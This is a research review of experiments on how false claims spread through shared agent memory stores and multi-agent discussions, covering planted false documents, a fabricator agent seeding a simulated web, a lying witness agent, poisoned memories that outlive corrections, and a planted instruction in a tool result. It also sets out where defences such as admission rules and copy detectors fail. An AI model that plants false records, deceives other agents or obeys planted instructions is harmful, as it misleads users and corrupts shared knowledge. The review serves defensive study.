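The provenance rule and the judge ranked the models in opposite order. When the store accepted everything, the rule counted 324 false claims from Opus 5 and 176 from Llama, whereas the judge counted 56 and 735. Opus 5 often cited a false document to hedge or comment on it, and Llama often repeated the falsehood without citing anything.

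Two people labelled 120 of the sentences without seeing the judge's labels. Each agreed with the judge on about 87% of them, and they agreed with each other on 96%. The judge tended to miss false claims that an agent attributed to a source, so the counts are probably somewhat low. The researchers checked the consumer's short answers with a simpler text match, which missed answers such as "20 percent" where the planted value was "a fifth". Correcting for such variants changed adoption by at most three percentage points.

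### One false record and nothing to compare it with

When the store contained exactly one false record and no true one, the consumer gave the false answer in 98% of cases on Qwen, 99% on Gemma, 99% on Llama and 97% on Opus 5. These figures come from 553 questions. In all 1,551 cases where the store had admitted nothing, the consumer replied that it did not know rather than inventing an answer.

The consumer's instructions help explain the near-total adoption. Its prompt described the store as a memory of vetted beliefs and told it to answer from "the shared beliefs below and nothing else", so an agent that had doubts about Maro Dain could express them only by disobeying. The scenarios were also fictional, so no model could know from its training who headed the board. The result shows that a stronger model gives no protection under these conditions, though Opus 5 might reject a false record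 if it could check it.

A small experiment suggests that a second source can stop agents from acting on a false memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave an access-control agent a false memory that a user called Alice was an administrator, when she was only allowed to view files. With nothing to check the memory against, five models mostly granted whatever an administrator could have, even when the memory was attributed to an unnamed user. They granted far less when the wording was tentative, for example that Alice was "probably" an administrator. When three of the models could also consult a staff directory with the correct entry, they made no wrong grants and still approved the legitimate requests. The test used only a few constructed scenarios, and the directory was always right, but it addresses the most important limitation of CPB-Live, whose consumer had no source besides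 the store.

### A true record beside the false one

CPB-Live has a weaker version of this second source, because in some runs the store also held a true record. The table shows how often the consumer gave only the false value.

| False records in the store | No true record | At least one true record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% of 553 answers | 15% of 160 answers |
| 2 | 95% of 22 answers | 0% of 8 answers |
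| 3 or more | 89% of 57 answers | 42% of 24 answers |

A competing true record clearly helped, but the 15% leaves out 46 answers that named both values. With those included, the consumer gave the false value in 60% of cases on Qwen, 43% on Gemma, 33% on Llama and 16% on Opus 5. An answer with both values is much less harmful than a wrong one if a person reads it, since the person can see the conflict, but a program that books an appointment with the first name it finds would not detect the conflict.

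The differences between models may come partly from the stores, which the agents had filled themselves. In the conflict scenarios, when the store accepted everything, agents on Qwen wrote 20 true and 18 false records, while agents on Opus 5 wrote 79 true and 12 false. The consumer on Opus 5 may therefore have had more true records to rely on.

Protection seems to fade as false records accumulate, though the bottom row is based on ten wrong answers out of 24, and the row above it shows the opposite. Research on conflicting sources makes the trend plausible. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on pairs of contradictory facts attributed to different sources. The models favored governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference, even though here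 too the repetition added no evidence.

All 192 answers in the right-hand column come from the conflict scenarios, the only ones in which a later document confirms the truth. In the county-board case, that document begins "Local records confirm". The consumer may have responded to this wording if the agents kept it in the store, so a true record without such support might give less protection.

### Who gets a claim into the store

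The admission rules differ in what they accept as support. Counting the agents that agree can overstate support because, as Qi, Xu and Li (2026) point out in *When Not to Write Memory*, five agents repeating a claim may all have copied one outdated note. Three of the rules in CPB-Live try to discount such copies. One, from Qi and colleagues, holds back every claim with related sources for review. Another, DEPEN, is an older method that infers from patterns of agreement which sources copy others.

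In the table, the percentages for false answers are out of all 100 configurations, while those for correct answers are out of the configurations that contained a true value. The ranges span the four models.

| Admission rule | What gets in | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | Every claim | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | Claims with a supporting document and no visible contradiction | 34–45% | 62–77% |
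| LLM judge | Whatever the team's own model approves | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent-source vote | Claims with two separate groups of sources, after merging copies | 11–18% | 17% |
| DEPEN | Claims with enough support after discounting suspected copiers | 11–18% | 15–17% |
| Review all correlated | Claims whose sources do not appear related | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Source-type gate | Claims with a fresh, authoritative source and no contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% |

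The three rules against copying avoided most false answers by leaving the store empty. In the 60 base configurations, they admitted no claims, true or false, with any of the four models. They probably rejected some genuine confirmations too. The register document about Petra Kyle repeats the web text almost word for word, so a text-similarity check would tend to treat it as a copy.

Qi and colleagues intended a human to review the claims that such a rule held back. On 120 human-labelled candidate memories, the rule admitted 88% of the good ones, and only 3.3% of those it admitted were bad. But it sent almost half of all candidates to review. In CPB-Live, held-back claims simply stayed out of the store. Qi and colleagues had planned to measure harm to later agents but had no results yet. The consumer's answers in CPB-Live are a first measurement of such harm, though only for short factual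 questions.

A rule can reject most false claims and still fail to protect the consumer. On Llama, the majority vote rejected 89% of the false claims it received, but the consumer still gave a false answer in 45% of configurations, compared with 47% when the store accepted everything. Most of Llama's false claims were restatements without a citation, which the vote rejected. The first version of a claim usually cited a document and was accepted, and that one record was enough to mislead the consumer.

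The strictness of the LLM judges depended heavily on the model. In the base configurations, Qwen approved all 78 claims it judged, and Gemma approved 253 of 258. Opus 5 was stricter. When it judged the Qwen team's claims, the damage fell from 147 to 78. When it judged its own team's claims, false answers fell from 44% to 19%, but correct answers also fell, from 73% to 40%.

The researchers also tested A-MemGuard, an existing defence that checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and with similar records. It rejected 18% of the false claims on Llama and at most 1% on the other models. The false claims came with documents that supported them, so A-MemGuard had little inconsistency to detect. On Opus 5, it rejected a third of the true claims and none of the false ones.

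### A false copy with an official label

The source-type gate has the best results in the table, with few false answers and almost as many correct ones as a store that accepts everything. It is also the simplest of the stricter rules, since it relies mostly on whether a document is labeled as a web text or an official register entry.

The gate's success depends on how the researchers distributed those labels. Every false record it admitted came from ten configurations per model, in which the second document reworded a false claim and carried an authoritative label. The consumer answered falsely in 70% of those configurations and in no others with the gate in place. If the researchers had labelled 30 false copies this way instead of ten, the 6% to 9% would probably have been about three times as high.

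The next table compares how often the consumer adopted the false claim for three kinds of copy. The last two rules are diagnostics that the researchers ran only with Qwen and Opus 5. One compares meaning instead of wording, and the other uses the researchers' own key to the copies.

| Admission rule | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy, web text | Reworded copy, authoritative label |
|---|---|---|---|
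| Share all | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| LLM judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independent-source vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type gate | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Comparison by meaning | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Known copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The independent-source vote failed when the copy used different words. The gate rejected both web-text versions because of their type, without detecting that they were copies. In further configurations, the researchers supplied copies of true claims as web texts, and the gate admitted none of them. A team whose agents learn mostly from ordinary web pages would store very little under this rule.

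Even a perfect copy detector would not keep out every false claim. The researchers also gave agents a false claim together with an independent, equally false statement from a register document. The rule with complete information about which statements were copies admitted the claim in 95% of these configurations, compared with 90% for true claims with independent support. With only ten configurations per model, this difference is not meaningful. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and a rule that checks only how they are related cannot detect this. Less can therefore be expected from Wang's registry checks or the lineage graph of Xie and colleagues when false content comes from a reputable source.

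Better rules are probably possible. CPB-Static, the other half of CPB, consists of fixed cases with a known right decision. On 400 of these cases, the best hand-written rule chose correctly 36.8% of the time, while a logistic regression trained on similar cases did so 64.5% of the time. However, the regression may have learned patterns specific to the benchmark, and it needs all the evidence for a case at once, which a live store does not have when a claim arrives.

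### Switching off the agents' access to the store

Write-back can make one false record look like several independent ones. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Memory Majority* how this can sustain itself. When the copies win a vote, the system saves the wrong conclusion as further evidence. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how the same loop can run through a searchable web.

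The CPB team tested how much this write-back contributed by rerunning the 60 base configurations without it. In those runs the agents could not read the store, but the admission rule and the consumer still could. The store accepted every claim both with and without write-back.

| | Opus 5, agents read the store | Opus 5, agents do not | Qwen, agents read the store | Qwen, agents do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
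| Claims per configuration | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims per configuration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Claims that declared a stored record as their basis | 189 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False records written | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Configurations with a false record | 42% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Propagation damage | 115 | 122 | 147 | 147 |
| False answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

On Opus 5, about three quarters of the claims disappeared, so most of what the agents proposed depended on reading the store. But only one fewer false record was written. The false claims came directly from the planted documents, usually in the first two rounds, before the store held much to repeat. Repetition added agreement to the store but barely increased the consumer's exposure to false claims.

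The share of false answers fell by four or five percentage points on both models, which is two or three configurations out of 60. Repetition may have made the consumer slightly more likely to adopt the error, but the researchers ran no statistical tests, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

The test was unlikely to find a large effect, because once the consumer is exposed at every read, extra copies from the agents cannot increase the damage. The two models tested were also poor choices for studying repeated falsehoods. In the same 60 configurations, Llama's agents wrote 307 false records, about ten times as many as either model's agents, but the researchers did not run the test with Llama.

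The store also had no vote whose result the copies could change. The loop that Lin and colleagues describe requires a system that counts supporting records, but this store admitted every claim without support. Whether write-back lets more false claims pass a majority vote remains untested.

### Arrival order and the absence of corrections

In ten pairs of configurations, the researchers changed only the order in which conflicting claims arrived. On Qwen, the order made no difference to the number of true and false records under any rule. When the store accepted everything, the order changed those numbers in six of the ten pairs on Gemma and in all ten on Llama. Both models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling does not explain the changes. An agent that sees one claim in the store before reading about the other may propose something different, which then becomes context for the other agents.

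False records that entered earlier also remained longer, because none were ever removed. In all but two of the runs with false records, the first entered in round one or two. The store had functions for contesting a record, lowering its status or replacing it, but none of the admission rules used them. Across the experiments, the researchers counted 1,695 false records and no corrections.

Every run ended after six rounds, so all of these lifetimes are right-censored. There were no corrections because the rules applied only to new claims, so their absence is not evidence that agents cannot recognize an old mistake or that removing a record would have failed.

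## False claims that remain after their authors stop

A false claim can persist after its author stops promoting it. In 2026, an investigation found that paid services had spread articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* cites this case and recreates it with agents. One agent promotes an invented claim and then stops, but its articles remain online.

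In each trial, six agents discuss one claim for ten rounds. One of them, the *fabricator*, has instructions to argue for the claim and never change its mind. The other five, the honest agents, have no instruction to favor it. The 540 claims are about things that don't exist, from consumer products to mathematical objects. The agents also have a small simulated web of real pages on related topics, none of which mention the invented thing.

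### One round on the shared web

Before the first round, only the fabricator acts, by sending a message and publishing an article. Each later round has four steps:

1. *Search.* Every agent searches the web for the exact wording of the claim and gets the top three results.
2. *Speak.* The agent reads these results, its neighbours' messages from the previous round and its own private memory. It then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain, and gives its reason in a message of up to 30 words.
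3. *Update memory.* The agent rewrites its private note on what it has read and concluded.
4. *Publish.* The fabricator posts another supporting article. An honest agent posts one too if it accepted the claim, which is a form of write-back. Everyone can find the new articles in the next round.

In one trial, agents running on GPT-5.5 discussed an invented product, the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. In round one, an honest agent's search returned the fabricator's article and two pages about real Xiaomi bands, and the agent said it was uncertain because it had no independent evidence. In round two, all three results were articles about the Rowan, one by the fabricator and two by honest agents that had already accepted the claim. A neighbour's message also supported the claim. The agent then accepted it and published its own article.

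### Acceptance and the last-entry round

The *group acceptance rate* R(t) is the share of honest agents that accept the claim in round t. The *last-entry round* is meant to capture speed. For a single agent, it is the latest round, from round two onwards, in which the agent accepts the claim after not accepting it in the round before:

Tᵢ = max{t ≥ 2 : sᵢ(t−1) ≠ accept and sᵢ(t) = accept},

where sᵢ(t) is agent i's answer in round t. The value for a claim is the highest value among its agents. Here is an invented example with five honest agents.

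| Agent | Answers | Last-entry round |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts in all ten rounds | Undefined |
| B | Uncertain in rounds 1 and 2, then accepts | 3 |
| C | Accepts in rounds 1 to 4, uncertain in round 5, then accepts | 6 |
| D | Rejects in all ten rounds | Undefined |
| E | Uncertain in round 1, accepts in rounds 2 to 7, then rejects | 2 |

R(10) is 60%, since A, B and C accept the claim at the end. The claim's last-entry round is 6. This average leaves out the agent that was never convinced and also agent A, the fastest to accept. Honest agents give no answer before round one, so A, which accepts at once, never switches from another answer to acceptance and has no value. Agent C also accepts at once, but it doubts the claim for one round before accepting it again, which gives it the latest value.

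This makes the study's comparison of speeds hard to interpret. With the Qwen models, the average last-entry round for a claim was 5.07 when all agents could read one another's messages and 3.73 when they formed two communities. The researchers suggest that conflicting messages delay acceptance in the larger audience. But every honest agent in the fully connected network also hears from the fabricator in round one, so more of them may accept the claim immediately and drop out of the average, leaving mainly the hesitant agents.

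### Reach by model, network and plausibility

The table shows how often each of ten models accepted the claims in round ten. The fabricator is at the root of the binary tree and in one of the two communities in the third network. The first column shows how often each model accepted the claims with no messages, articles or memory.

| Model | Asked alone | Fully connected | Binary tree | Two communities |
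|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 91.6% | 88.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 50.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 38.9% | 33.7% |
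| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

The network made little difference for most models, probably because all agents could find the articles through search regardless of who their neighbours were. Opus 5 is the main exception.

The differences between models partly reflect how well each model writes false articles, because the fabricator normally ran on the same model as its audience. When Qwen3-8B was the fabricator for every model in a test on 100 sampled claims, acceptance in the fully connected network was only 10.0% for Opus 5, 17.6% for Sonnet 5 and 30.6% for GPT-5.5. Acceptance was 81.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, higher than when Llama-3.1-8B was also the fabricator.

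More agents accepted the more plausible claims. Across the four Qwen models and all three networks, acceptance averaged 97.8% for highly plausible claims, 96.0% for moderately plausible ones, 83.9% for implausible ones and 82.4% for impossible ones. The figure for impossible claims may exaggerate how readily agents believe them. One such claim is that a 2024 paper identified the largest prime number and claimed that no larger prime exists. An agent could accept that this paper exists and still know that there is no largest prime.

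The researchers also tested whether agents acted on the claims. For 260 of the claims, they later asked the honest agents for three recommendations, such as three band members to follow. When agents answered from what they had already seen, the invented name appeared in 62.6% of the answers from Qwen3-8B, 35.5% from GPT-5.5 and 15.3% from Opus 5.

### When the fabricator falls silent

In the withdrawal test, the fabricator was active through round four and then stopped. Its articles stayed searchable, and the honest agents kept their memories and continued to round ten. The researchers report acceptance for rounds five and ten. In round five, the agents still received the fabricator's last message, sent in round four.

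| Model | Plausibility | Round 5 | Round 10, fabricator silent | Round 10, fabricator active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | High | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| | Moderate | 95.0% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| | Implausible | 74.1% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| | Impossible | 71.4% | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | High | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| | Moderate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| | Implausible | 50.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
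| | Impossible | 56.9% | 56.9% | 57.9% |

Acceptance of the false claims barely changed after the fabricator stopped, and keeping the fabricator active raised it by at most 2.6 percentage points. The claims were still widely accepted when the runs ended, six rounds after the fabricator stopped, so their full lifetimes are unknown.

But when the fabricator stopped publishing, almost everything the agents had been reading remained. By then it had published up to five articles, each of which had to state the claim directly. The agents kept searching for the same sentence, so these articles alone could fill the three search results. An agent that accepted the claim in round five and again in round ten may have drawn the same conclusion from the same articles. The test shows that stopping the source is not enough while its articles remain, but it doesn't show how long agents would keep accepting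 the claim without them.

### Articles, messages and memory

The researchers switched off search, messages and memory in different combinations to see which channel mattered most. These runs used Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network.

| Channels available | Acceptance in round 10 |
|---|---|
| Memory | 6.6% |
| Messages | 27.5% |
| Messages and memory | 29.8% |
| Search | 85.0% |
| Search and memory | 86.0% |
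| Search and messages | 88.2% |
| All three | 84.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, the high reach seems to come mostly from each agent reading the same articles, not from agents persuading one another. In a separate test, the model answered once, without any interaction, after seeing ten search results. It accepted 88.1% of the claims when one of the ten results was a fabricated article and at least 98.0% when five or more were.

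Memory may still preserve false claims, despite its low figure. An agent with only memory sees the claim in the question but never reads any support for it, so it has little to remember. To test persistence, the researchers would have had to let agents accept a claim first and then cut off search and messages.

They also varied when honest agents could publish. Acceptance was 84.4% when these agents published only after accepting the claim, 83.1% when they never published and 80.4% when they could publish whatever their view. This fits the small effect of switching off write-back in CPB-Live. But the fabricator kept publishing in all three conditions, so the test doesn't show what the honest agents' articles contribute once the fabricator stops. Those articles may also matter more to a cautious model. The GPT-5.5 agent in the wristband example looked for more than one source, and other honest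 agents' articles seemed to provide them.

### Warnings before, corrections after

The researchers tried two preventive measures from the start of a trial and two corrective ones from round six, after the fabricator had stopped. The preventive measures were a reminder to agents to judge independently and assess information before relying on it, and labels marking the original background pages as official sources. One corrective measure added a single refutation article to the web, and the other sent every honest agent a platform notice that the claim was false. All these runs used Qwen3-8B in the fully connected network.

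| Measure | Acceptance in round 10 | Claims that all five honest agents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Official-source labels | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutation article | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Platform notice | 27.8% | 10.9% |

Only the two corrective measures named the false claim, so this result doesn't show that correction works better than prevention. A label on the official pages gave agents no reason to doubt the invented thing, because those pages never mentioned it. A warning before round one that named the claim might have worked at least as well as the notice.

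The refutation article had to rank among the top three results, and by the end of round five it could have been competing with five articles from the fabricator and 25 from the honest agents. All agents entered the same query, so the refutation probably reached either all of them or none. This would explain why claims that still had unanimous support account for 53.0 of the 57.1 points of remaining acceptance. Write-back may also do harm even if it barely increases reach, because the extra articles can push a correction out of the top three results.

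The notice avoided this problem because every honest agent received it directly. It was also more authoritative, stating that a review had found the claim false and telling agents not to treat it as fact, while the refutation articles mostly argued that the evidence was insufficient. Some of the notice's effect may therefore be obedience, as with the official-looking claims in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Even so, more than a quarter of the answers in round ten accepted the claim. Agents normally saw only their neighbours' latest messages, so they may have seen the notice just once, while the false articles, which none of these measures deleted, kept appearing in searches.

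### A false witness leaves the discussion

Honest agents on the shared web had no evidence of their own about the invented things. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did have evidence of their own. Five agents each saw some of an object's moves, such as those of a turnip that went from a pantry to a box, then to a bottle and back to the pantry. No agent saw every move, but together they could work out where the turnip ended up. In the deceptive runs, one of the two agents that had seen the last move lied, for example by saying that the turnip had since returned to the bottle.

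The researchers ran an honest and a deceptive version of 120 stories with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5). They counted a majority when at least three of the four agents other than the deceiver agreed.

| Final result | Honest runs | Deceptive runs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the planted false location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
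| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

In another test with GPT-5.5, the deceiver testified and then left before the three rounds of discussion. The remaining agents reached a true majority in 37 of 120 runs, compared with 93 when the departing agent left no information. In the last round, 273 agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them endorsed it.

Yan and colleagues conclude that honest agents keep false testimony circulating without its author. But the original text remained available, as it did on the shared web. Every agent received a board with all the testimony in each round, so agents could have taken the false account from the board rather than from one another.

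The drop from 72.5% to 14.2% also overstates the agents' failure. The researchers had checked that the testimony in each deceptive run fits two accounts, one ending at the true location and one at the false, depending on which witness is unreliable. An agent that saw neither the last move nor what followed has no firm basis for choosing between them, so "unknown" is a sensible answer. The clearest errors are the 43.3% of runs in which a majority settled on the false location.

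Three extra agents that only read the finished discussions reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but found the truth about equally often, in 32 runs compared with 31. Yan and colleagues call such observers cautious but not corrective. Since the testimony supported two accounts, one could expect little more than caution from them.

### Misled agents among better-informed ones

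A majority can protect a group when its members have a sound basis for the right answer. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle et al., 2026) studied debates in which no agent set out to deceive. Some agents had a misleading passage in their prompts, while the others had only the question. The tasks covered factual questions, everyday ethics and WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B and GLM-4.7-Flash.

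Accuracy fell by between 2.2% and 10.3% when one agent in a group of three was misled, compared with between 12.9% and 17.2% when a misled agent worked alone. The group's loss was smaller partly because two of its three agents never read the passage. But on WinoGrande, groups lost less accuracy than a single agent even when every member was misled.

The researchers also followed misled agents that started with the wrong WinoGrande answer in groups of five. When two members of the group were uninformed (had not read the misleading passage), 8.0% of the misled agents switched to the right answer by the end of the debate. When three were uninformed, 20.5% did. The increase supports the idea that a majority helps, but even then about four in five misled agents ended up wrong. If the group votes, an uninformed majority therefore wins mainly by outvoting the misled agents rather than convincing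 them.

Wrong answers could even be more persistent than right ones. In the Llama debates, the next agent repeated a misled agent's answer more often than an uninformed agent's, by 10.4 percentage points on the factual questions and 7.7 on WinoGrande. With GLM, these gaps were below one point.

Several features of the three experiments could explain why false claims did so much better in the first two.

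| | Invented claims on a shared web | False testimony about an object | Misleading passages in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What agents can check against** | Related pages that never mention the invented thing | Partial observations and an honest witness | The question and their own knowledge |
| **Who reads the false text** | Every honest agent, through search | Every agent, on the board | Only the misled agents |
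| **Effort to persuade** | An agent that always argues for the claim | A witness that sticks to a false story | None |
| **What is counted** | Each honest agent's acceptance | The majority among the other four agents | Mostly the accuracy of the group's answer |

The misleading passages were also fairly weak. The model that wrote them had instructions not to give the wrong answer explicitly. In one passage, meant to suggest that Laos has the calling code 855, it even wrote that the code belongs to another country. When all five Llama agents had read a misleading passage about a WinoGrande sentence, their vote was still right 85.7% of the time, compared with 93.8% when none had.

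Who reads the false text is probably one of the most important differences. In the messages-only condition on the shared web, which is the closest to a debate, honest agents heard the fabricator's claim but could not find its articles. Acceptance was 27.5%, compared with 84.4% with all channels. Access does not explain the whole gap, because an article also has room for far more argument than a 30-word message. A direct test would let only one or two of the five honest agents use the search tool and then count how many of the others accept the claim.

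## What is left after a planted record is corrected or deleted

On the shared web, the false articles stayed online, and the researchers could only add a refutation or send a notice. Whoever runs a memory store can overwrite or delete the false record itself, but the error may remain in records derived from it, such as the crew booking in the furniture example. An agent searching the store may also retrieve older copies of the error instead of the correction, and a deletion can remove correct records too.

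Most experiments on this problem follow a single agent that reads its own earlier records. One experiment tested a store that several agents share, but it examined the storage software, not the agents' answers.

### A corrected value in a shared store

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial shared-memory service for groups of agents, while it was running. They built the service themselves and acknowledge that their test is not an independent audit. A program played the part of the agents, so the results don't show what a language model would do with the records.

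For each of 100 facts, the program wrote two records that gave different values for the same property, such as the region where a billing service runs. It did this once with a short delay between the writes and once with both at the same time, for a total of 200 pairs and 400 writes. In ordinary use, the second record of a pair could be a correction of the first.

MemClaw checks a new record before and after saving it. First, a duplicate filter compares the record's text with existing records and rejects it if it is a near copy. Once the record is saved, a contradiction detector looks for an older record that gives the same property a different value. If it finds one, it marks the older record as outdated and links the new record to it. Searches for active records then exclude the outdated one.

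In all 90 pairs where both records entered the store, the detector marked the older one as outdated within about six seconds. But the duplicate filter had rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Margalit and colleagues consider the order of the two checks a design fault. A natural correction repeats the original sentence with one word changed, so the filter can reject it as a duplicate before it reaches the detector.

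The fault is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence of how common it is. Of the 194 successful writes, 180 belong to the 90 complete pairs, and the other 14 must come from 14 different pairs. The filter can therefore have accepted an old value and rejected its correction in at most 14 of the 200 pairs. It rejected both records in the remaining 96 pairs. Most of the rejected texts were exact duplicates, possibly because the program used every fact twice.

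The researchers also report no stale reads, which they define as searches that return more than one active record for the same fact. This measure can't detect the failure they warn about. If the filter rejects a correction, the old value remains the only active record, so a search returns one result and isn't counted as a stale read.

None of the pairs had other records derived from them. If an agent had booked a server in the old region and saved the booking, that record would describe something else, and the detector would have no basis for connecting it to the outdated one. Recorded links between records could help. In another test, the program wrote 50 chains of four records, with each record naming the one it came from, and could trace all 50 chains from the last record back to the first. A repair has to follow the links the other way, from the false original to everything derived from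 it. It also depends on agents recording the links, which the test program always did but some agents in CPB-Live never did.

### How old answers crowd out a correction

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) study how memories derived from a wrong record affect its correction in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*. They gave one agent a memory and 190 questions from existing benchmarks. For each question, they stored an old answer borrowed from a different question. For a question about what a grandmother had given as a gift, the old answer was "7 years" and the right one was a necklace.

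The researchers tested each question under three histories. In the first, the old answer entered the store once. In the second, the agent also retrieved it six times without writing anything. In the third, each of the six retrievals produced a new record based on the old answer, leaving six descendants. The researchers then added the same verified correction to all three stores, ran 30 read-only queries, and asked for a final answer.

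They use four measures:

- *Echo Density* (ED) is the share of the search results that the old answer and its descendants occupy, with more weight for higher ranks: ED = Σ wᵣbᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ. Here r is the rank of a result and wᵣ = 1/log₂(r + 1) its weight. The value of bᵣ is 1 for the old answer and its descendants and 0 for everything else, and sᵣ is the result's similarity in meaning to the original record.
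- The *Reconsolidation Resistance Index* (RRI) describes how well the old answer withstands the correction: RRI = ½ · min(1, ED_after / ED_before) + ½ · ED_after / (ED_after + C_after). C_after is the density of the correction itself, calculated in the same way.
- *Windowed Echo Persistence* (WEP) averages ED over the 30 read-only queries, by taking the mean of each pair of neighbouring queries and then the mean of those 29 values.
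- The *Decision Contamination Effect* (DCE) compares the final answer with both candidates: DCE = max(0, (E − G)/4). A judge model scores from 0 to 4 how closely the answer matches the old answer (E) and the right one (G).

Suppose a search returns five results. Before the correction, all five are copies of the old answer with a similarity of 0.9, so ED is 0.90. After it, the correction ranks first and four copies fill the other places. The five rank weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95, and the copies account for 1.95. ED is now 0.9 × 1.95/2.95, or 0.59. The correction has a density of 1/2.95, or 0.34. RRI is ½ × 0.59/0.90 + ½ × 0.59/(0.59 + 0.34), or about 0.65. If the same five results come back for all 30 queries, WEP is also 0.59. DCE is 0 if the agent answers "a necklace" and 1 if it answers "7 years".

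The ranges in the table cover four memory systems. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the answers.

| | Stored once or only read | Written back six times |
|---|---|---|
| ED before the correction | 0.39–0.40 | 0.93 |
| RRI of the search results | 0.45 | 0.76–0.79 |
| WEP | 0.19–0.20 | 0.66–0.68 |
| Final answers that adopt the old answer | 0% | 19.5–23.2% |
| Correct final answers | 98.4% | 64.2–68.4% |

Every store received the same correction. Repeatedly reading the old answer did no harm, but writing it back to the store did. In one case, the user asked for a former surname, all five search results were copies of the old answer, and the agent answered wrongly. In another case, about the date of a picnic, the agent gave the old date even though the correction ranked first.

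The copies persisted after writing to the store stopped. In three of the systems, ED was 0.660 at the first read-only query and 0.654 at the thirtieth. This is expected, since every query searched the same records. The test ended after 30 queries, before the old answer disappeared, so it doesn't show how long the answer would last or how it would fare in a busy store where new records compete with it.

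The descendants were also artificial. In the published examples, each one repeats the question and the old answer in nearly the same words, which helps it rank high when the agent asks that question. An agent's own summaries would vary more and might rank lower. The agreement between memory systems is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four had the same ED to three decimals at all 30 queries. RRI was 0.45 in the stores without descendants, where 98.4% of the answers were right, so a correction that worked can still have an RRI near the middle of the scale.

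I would be surprised if crowding depended on who wrote the copies, since a search ranks records mainly by their text.

A shared store should therefore have the same problem, perhaps sooner, because several agents can write copies at once. The study does not test this.

Li and colleagues also built a filter that sits between the search and the answer. It lets through one record per family of descendants, excludes records that a verified correction has replaced, and steers the model towards verified evidence. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0%. The lower figure appears to average the write-back runs with the read-only ones, where there was little to repair, so the gain for stores with descendants was probably larger. Excluding the replaced records alone cut the share of old answers from 10.6% to 1.0% but left accuracy at 82.0%, because the agent still needed a source for the right answer. When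 the correction was missing or unreliable, the full filter reduced accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%. The filter also relied on the benchmark's labels to identify which records belong to the same family.

### Retrieving the original or a descendant

Descendants also appear when memory software writes its own records. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on series of 3 to 35 tasks, with a new session for each task. During the first session, a tool returned a result that contained a planted instruction (not a false fact), for example to recommend a particular hotel. After every session, one of five memory systems stored what it had extracted.

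The researchers then looked at the later sessions that retrieved planted content. They classed an entry as original if the memory system wrote it in the first session, and as a descendant if it was added later. The last three columns of the table break down the sessions in the second column.

| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved planted content | Original only | Descendants only | Both |
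|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 31.7% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 81.9% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 77.3% | 1.7% | 21.0% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 78.1% | 0.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 62.4% | 6.6% | 31.1% |

The original was the more common source in every system, so deleting it would have helped a great deal. But the agent retrieved at least one descendant in 18% to 40% of these sessions. If the originals had been deleted and nothing else had changed, the agent would still have read planted content in about 36% of all later sessions with A-MEM and 6% with Graphiti.

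That is only a rough estimate, because nobody deleted anything in this study. An early deletion would have prevented many of the descendants, while a late one might have moved some descendants up in the search results. "The original" can also mean several entries, and an operator who finds only one of them would leave more behind. The benchmark also excluded retrieved memories from what it saved after each session, so a system that saves the whole conversation would probably produce more descendants.

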